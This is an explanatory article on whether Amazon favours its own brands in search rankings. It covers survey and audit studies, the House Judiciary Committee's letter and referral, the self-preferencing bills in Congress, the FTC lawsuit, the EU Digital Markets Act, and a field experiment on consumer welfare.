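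In their January 2024 survey of 300 British online shoppers, 78 percent thought Amazon favoured products it supplied over the same products from other sellers. The Markup had portrayed customers as unsuspecting, and in its survey only 17 percent of Americans expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands. The questions were different enough that both results could be right. People may suspect Amazon of bias in general without expecting to see its brands at the top of any given search.

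In *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), Dash and co-authors compared the sponsored and unsponsored "related products" that Amazon recommends on the pages of backpacks and batteries. As The Markup reported, they found the sponsored recommendations significantly more biased towards Amazon's private labels. These recommendations appear on product pages, not in search results, but the pattern is similar to the one in The Markup's data, where Amazon's advantage was largest in the listings it promotes. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) later presented a series of investigations into self-preferencing at Amazon and discussed how regulators could use such audits.

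### The drop in October 2023

In all of these studies, favouritism is hard to separate from product qualities that outsiders can't see. Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, partly avoided this problem by looking for changes over time. Products rarely become much more or less appealing within a few weeks, so if Amazon's brands suddenly move in the rankings and others don't, Amazon has probably changed how it treats them.

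For *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites, from late June 2023 to March 2024, and kept the first three pages of each, more than 8 million listings in total. Until October 2023, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than their price, ratings, Prime eligibility and sponsorship would predict. The advantage fell to about 20 places that month and stayed there. An earlier version, *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024), compared Amazon with 142 other common brands. Amazon's advantage was the largest before the change and at the 98th percentile afterwards.

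Only about a quarter of the drop came from Amazon ranking the same products lower. The rest came from products that disappeared from the first three pages. The likelihood of appearing there also fell by about 8 percentage points among products still on sale, so the change isn't explained by Amazon discontinuing some of its brands at the time.

The timing suggests that Amazon was responding to regulators. In September 2023 the European Union named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which forbids such platforms to rank their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The FTC sued Amazon the same month, in part over biased search results. But Amazon's brands lost ground outside Europe too, including in the United States, so the EU law can't be the whole explanation unless Amazon applied it worldwide. In slides for a February 2025 conference, Waldfogel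 (2025) wrote that the change was "perhaps" due to the new law and other pressures, or "perhaps something else".

In its public compliance report of March 2024, Amazon stated that its ranking models do not distinguish between its own products and those of third parties. Waldfogel inferred that if this was true in March 2024, and Amazon's products had ranked higher until the previous autumn, then Amazon had been favouring them before the change. Alternatively, the products may have deserved their old positions, and Amazon may have pushed them down too far in order to satisfy regulators. Waldfogel accepted that this could have left shoppers worse off. In that case, Amazon would still have been treating its own brands differently from others, but to their disadvantage.

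Amazon's brands fell most near the top of the results, where the number of their listings ranked better than about 30th dropped by roughly half. Amazon could reply that some of this drop came from showing fewer "featured from our brands" listings, not from a change to the formula that ranks everything else. Waldfogel's data can't be used to check this, because they record whether a listing was sponsored but not whether it carried that label. The label was still in use in 2022, when Farronato and colleagues programmed their extension to look for it, but none of these studies establishes whether Amazon has kept it since.

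## The findings in the argument over banning self-preferencing

### The letter to Andy Jassy

On 18 October 2021, four days after The Markup published its investigation, five members of the House Judiciary Committee wrote to Andy Jassy, who had replaced Jeff Bezos as Amazon's chief executive that summer. Three were Democrats: Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the committee, David Cicilline and Pramila Jayapal. The other two, Ken Buck and Matt Gaetz, were Republicans. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, received a copy but did not sign.

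In their letter, members of the House Judiciary Committee (2021) contrasted The Markup's findings and the Reuters documents from India with what Amazon had told the committee in 2019 and 2020. They wrote that Amazon had at best misled the committee, and that at worst its representatives "may have lied to Congress". They gave the company until 1 November to answer five demands, three of which concerned sellers' data and the Reuters documents. The other two asked for a sworn account of how Amazon advantages its own products in its search rankings, "including through sponsored results that are undisclosed", and a response to The Markup's report explaining why Amazon did not label the listings for its brands as advertisements.

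The members described the study carelessly. They wrote that it covered 3,492 popular products, when it covered 3,492 searches. They quoted The Markup on Amazon placing its products above competitors with better ratings and more reviews, but left out that this happened in only 28 percent of cases. They also didn't mention the stronger result, the gap between Amazon's share of the top spots and its share of the listings.

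Amazon spokesperson Brooke Oberwetter replied that the company "did not mislead the committee" and had tried to correct the record on inaccurate articles. The Markup reported in *Citing Markup Investigation, Lawmakers Demand Answers from Amazon* that Amazon had not asked it for any corrections. The article also quotes a representative of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, who had read the findings "with great interest", and Karl Racine, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., who said they "reinforce our concerns". Racine was already suing Amazon, and the British regulator said the findings matched its existing areas of inquiry, so neither comment shows that The Markup prompted a new case.

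### The referral to the Justice Department

Amazon answered the committee with Brian Huseman's letter, which described the placements as routine marketing. On 9 March 2022 the same five members asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether Amazon and its executives had obstructed Congress. Of the four companies the committee had investigated, including Apple, Facebook and Google, Amazon was the only one that committee members accused of illegal obstruction, according to Fox Business' *Amazon flagged to Justice Department for possible criminal obstruction of Congress*.

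Most of the 24-page referral is about whether Amazon used sellers' data to develop competing products. The passage on search is much shorter and relies on the Reuters documents and The Markup's investigation. The House Judiciary Committee members cited The Markup's finding that Amazon placed its own products ahead of competitors' and its claim that brand status alone could predict first place in seven cases out of ten. They also repeated its figure for the share of clicks that go to the first three items, to show what rivals stood to lose, and pointed to the hidden "sponsored" tag on Amazon's placements, which Huseman had not addressed.

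The members of Congress complained mainly that Amazon had withheld evidence. They had asked for sworn answers and business records, but Amazon sent an unsworn letter and no records that supported its account of its algorithms. It also refused to hand over its internal investigations into the use of sellers' data, citing attorney-client privilege. The members replied that Congress does not recognise that privilege, and that it would not protect ordinary business documents just because a lawyer had reviewed them. On search, they had no internal evidence to help them decide between The Markup's outside measurements and Amazon's assurances.

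In the October letter, the members had warned Amazon about the laws against perjury and false statements. The referral relied instead on obstruction of Congress. That offence requires someone to know about a congressional inquiry and "corruptly" try to influence or impede it, which can include making misleading statements or withholding information. In a footnote, the members cited a court decision that a literally true statement may still be misleading, so its truth may not be a complete defence.

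Amazon said in 2019 that it ignores private-label status "when ranking shopping results." That could be literally true if "featured from our brands" placements are marketing. The statement could still mislead a committee that wanted to know whether shoppers saw Amazon's products first. But Amazon had described its "merchandising placements" elsewhere in the same answers, which would make it harder to prove that the company meant to hide them.

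Amazon spokesperson Alex Haurek said there was "no factual basis" for the accusation and pointed to the huge amount of information the company had provided. The Justice Department did not respond to The Markup's request for comment for *House Antitrust Committee Accuses Amazon of Lying to Congress*, and no charges have become public. A referral from members of Congress does not oblige prosecutors to act or explain themselves, so their silence doesn't show whether they examined the evidence.

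### The bills in Congress

The Markup published its findings when Congress was already debating self-preferencing. Four months earlier, in June 2021, House members had introduced two bills that addressed it. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have prohibited dominant platforms from favouring their own products in search results and from using sellers' non-public data to compete with those sellers. Amazon could have kept Amazon Basics under that bill, but the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have prohibited a dominant platform from running a marketplace and also selling on it in competition with other businesses.

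The House Judiciary Committee approved both bills the same month. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, said the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would authorise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to break up companies. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, announced a Senate version of the ranking bill on 14 October 2021, the day The Markup's story appeared. The House bill was already four months old, so the shared date is not evidence that the story influenced the legislation.

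The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the ranking bill by 16 votes to 6 on 20 January 2022, as DiMolfetta and Arcieri (2022) reported. Support was weaker than that count suggests. Several senators withdrew amendments but wanted their objections addressed before a full Senate vote, according to The Hill's *Senate panel advances bill blocking tech giants from favoring own products*. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it and both House bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

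Grassley, Klobuchar and four other senators introduced a revised *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) on 10 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would apply to companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion whose platforms reach 34 percent of Americans over 12, or 34 percent of households through paid subscriptions.

The U.S. Senate text would bar a platform from treating its own products more favourably in "any user interface", including search, unless it applied neutral standards to all similar businesses. As a defence, the platform would have to prove that it had not materially harmed competition and would not do so. The bar for harm is low, since the bill counts any reasonable risk to competition that is more than trivial. A separate, general ban on self-preferencing applies only where the conduct would materially harm competition,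 so whoever brought the case would presumably have to prove that harm.

The bill's phrase "any user interface" would weaken Amazon's main reply to The Markup, because the top spot is part of the interface whether Amazon calls the listing there a search result or merchandising. A slot that rivals can't bid for would also be hard to defend as neutral. The bill is less clear about brands that other companies own but sell only on Amazon, because the rule covers a platform's favouring of its own products. The Markup counted these brands together with Amazon's own, so an enforcer could not simply use its percentages.

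The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all sue. Penalties would run from 1 to 10 percent of the company's US revenue for the period of the violation, and courts could make executives of repeat offenders forfeit a year's pay.

Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reported that technology companies and their trade groups opposed the bill at once. Apple called it "European-style regulation", according to iClarified's *Apple Slams Revived US Antitrust Bill as 'European-Style Regulation'* (2026). In September, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, was still campaigning against it in *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026). This bill will expire too unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

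### The FTC's lawsuit

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon on 26 September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in online retail and in services for sellers. In its announcement, the FTC alleged that Amazon biased its search results towards its own products "over ones that Amazon knows are of better quality". This allegation goes further than The Markup could, because star ratings and review counts don't show what Amazon knows.

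The complaint's supporting passage, however, is about "recommendation widgets", which are scrolling sets of suggested products. The FTC (2023) alleged that Amazon buried unpaid results under these widgets, and that the widgets displayed Amazon's private-label goods over others. One example was a widget for expert recommendations. The FTC blacked out much of this passage in the version it first made public. A less redacted version describes Amazon promoting products such as the Kindle as recommended by expert reviewers when they had not earned the recommendation, according to ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*. The Markup had left such widgets out of its study, so the two sets of evidence barely overlap.

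The public text of the widget passage does not name The Markup. It quotes an Amazon executive who "reportedly" said that putting "our badges" on products that hadn't earned them seemed "a little bit against the customer, as well as anti-competitive". That resembles what JT Meng told The Markup about the "Amazon's Choice" badge, but the FTC gave no source for the quotation. In its series index, *Amazon's Advantage*, The Markup said the lawsuit had "reached the same conclusion" two years later, but did not claim to have inspired it.

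Self-preferencing also has a smaller role in the case than the announcement suggests. The FTC accuses Amazon of blocking competition by punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and by requiring sellers to use its warehousing and delivery service to qualify for Prime. It presents the biased widgets as evidence that Amazon has monopoly power. It argues that a shop in a competitive market would lose customers if it made its search worse, and that Amazon did not lose enough to make it stop. The FTC could therefore win without the court deciding that favouring one's own brands is illegal, and an order against the two practices would not have to change how Amazon ranks products.

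In October 2026 Amazon and the FTC were still arguing over when the trial should begin. It was due to start in late March 2027, but a California judge had called a January start for that state's case against Amazon unrealistic, which threatened to delay the other trials, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. The FTC filed a separate suit over Amazon's advertising prices in August 2026.

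### The European rule on ranking

The European Union already has a ban of the kind Congress has debated. Article 6(5) of its Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers such as Amazon from favouring their own products and requires them to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. The act defines ranking broadly, as the relative prominence a platform gives to goods or services, whatever technology it uses to present them, so a reserved place at the top of the page would probably count. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or 20 percent for repeated violations.

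Amazon has had to comply since March 2024. That month the European Commission, which enforces the act, said it was gathering information on whether Amazon favoured its own brands in its store. In March 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Google had favoured its own services in search results, and the next month it fined Apple and Meta under other parts of the act. By April 2025 it had not opened a formal case over Amazon's rankings.

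### Would a ban help?

Much of the argument for a ban is about sellers. Some told The Markup that they had sold their business or given up on certain products because of Amazon's brands. The FTC alleges that an advertised product on Amazon is 46 times as likely to get a click as one that isn't advertised. That ratio partly reflects which products sellers choose to advertise, but it suggests how much sellers could lose when Amazon takes the first advertising slot for itself.

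A seller's loss is not enough to justify a ban, though, because sellers also lose when a rival offers something better or cheaper. Supporters therefore add that Amazon, unlike an ordinary rival, has a conflict of interest because it both runs the marketplace and sells on it. This argument doesn't depend on The Markup's exact percentages, because a company in that position has a reason to favour itself even if it hasn't yet done so, and outsiders would struggle to detect it if it did.

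Supporters of a ban also object that the steering is hidden, and The Markup's survey suggests that few shoppers expect it. This is a good argument for clearer labels but a weaker one for a ban, since a shopper who knows that a listing is Amazon's own can skip it.

Opponents reply that shops have always sold their own brands and put them where customers will see them. In *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), a coalition of organisations and individuals told senators that the bill would restrict "common, overwhelmingly procompetitive behavior". The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, had earlier argued in *Platform Self-Preferencing* that the 2021 Senate draft wrongly presumed self-preferencing to be harmful, overlooked its benefits to consumers, and gave regulators power they could use for political ends.

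The comparison with supermarkets is a better defense of Amazon owning brands than of how it ranks them. A supermarket buys most of what it sells and chooses what to stock, while Amazon invites independent merchants to sell on its site, charges them fees and then competes with them. Those merchants also have fewer good alternatives than a food company that one chain turns away, unless physical shops count, as Amazon argues they do.

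Both sides say they are defending shoppers, and those claims can be tested. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had earlier found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than their measured qualities explained. In a 2025 field experiment, they used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from people shopping on the site, then estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay. Someone willing to pay $20 for batteries that cost $14 gets a surplus of $6. Researchers can't observe the $20 directly, so they infer it from people's choices.

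Removing Amazon's brands cut estimated consumer surplus by about 5.5 percent. Shoppers could still buy other products, but on average the alternatives were worth less to them for the price. Keeping Amazon's brands available but placing them lower on the page produced no estimated gain for shoppers.

Removing Amazon's brands is closer to what the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would do. The 5.5 percent loss is an argument against that act, though it probably overestimates the loss the act would cause, because Amazon could sell its brands and another owner might keep offering the same batteries at a similar price. Demoting the brands is closer to what the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would do. Demotion didn't help shoppers, as it should have if Amazon's promotion were pushing them towards worse products. That counts against the claim that favourable ranking makes shoppers worse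 off in the short run. It doesn't show that the ranking is neutral, since Amazon can favour a product that people are happy to buy.

The experiment leaves out most of what supporters of a ban care about. It changed the page for individual shoppers while the rest of the market carried on as before, so rival sellers had no reason to cut prices, improve their products or launch new ones. When the senators reintroduced their bill, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, said it would ensure that "innovation – not incumbency – determines who wins", in a statement published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. His prediction is about which companies would enter a market over several years. Neither version of the page could include products that sellers had decided not to launch, such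 as Brandon Fuhrmann's dishware.

Amazon's case could also be stronger in the long run, because a ban might discourage the company from developing cheap products or lead it to raise seller fees to recover the lost income. The experiment does not account for fairness to sellers, who may lose sales even when shoppers are no worse off.
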